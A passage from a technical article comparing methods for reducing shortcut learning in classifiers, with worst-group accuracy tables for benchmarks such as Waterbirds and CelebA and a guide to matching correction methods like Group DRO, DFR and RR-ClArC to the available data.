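Group methods have done much better on standard benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues collected these worst-group accuracies in 2022. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a shortcut for the label "toxic".

| Benchmark | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
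| Waterbirds | 56 | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA hair colour | 1,387 | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | groups overlap | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The hair colour row is the most useful because the 2026 study used the same collection and shortcut. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 40 points when the smallest group had 1,387 pictures. When that group had eight pictures, the gain was 1.2 points in one version and 2.4 in the other.

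The benchmark networks were also pretrained on ImageNet or large collections of text, while Delzer and Bender's were not. Without pretraining, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 88.3% to 85.0% on CelebA. The tiny groups are therefore a more likely explanation for the poor hair-colour results in 2026 than the lack of pretraining, although the two studies also used different networks and image sizes.

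The benchmark table contains no explanation-guided methods, so it can't show whether they would keep their lead with larger groups. Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmark suites with mixed results. In some of them, ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. To their knowledge, none of these suites includes RR-ClArC or distillation. They also suggest using Group DRO while fine-tuning with RR-ClArC or projection, since both already need the labels, but they haven't tested this.

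### Matching a method to the data

The suggestions below are inferences from these results and earlier tests of each method. The group sizes are rough guides, since no study has measured the size at which one approach starts to outperform the other.

| What the developer has | First method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 or more held-out pictures in every group, and a network trained on a large general collection beforehand | DFR | The network may not have learned the right features |
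| Group labels for all training pictures, with hundreds or more in the smallest group | Group DRO with strong weight decay or early stopping | The network may memorise the rare group |
| Group labels for a validation set only | DFR on part of that set, or Just Train Twice | Too few labelled pictures may remain for choosing settings |
| Only a few pictures in a rare group, but one class with many examples both with and without the shortcut | RR-ClArC, or projection if there is little time for tuning | The CAV may include useful features, and the validation set may select a poor network |
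| An empty group, and an artifact that is easy to cut out and paste | Adding the artifact to the other classes, as in A-ClArC | The pasted artifact may differ from real ones |
| An empty group, a shortcut that can't be pasted, and an expert who can judge altered pictures | Counterfactual knowledge distillation | The generator may change the class or produce pictures the expert can't judge |
| An artifact in a clearly marked region, with masks for some pictures | RRR | The network may still respond to the artifact between training examples |
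| No labels and no known shortcut | A search with SpRAy and individual internal features, before any correction | The search may miss the shortcut or mislabel the rare groups |
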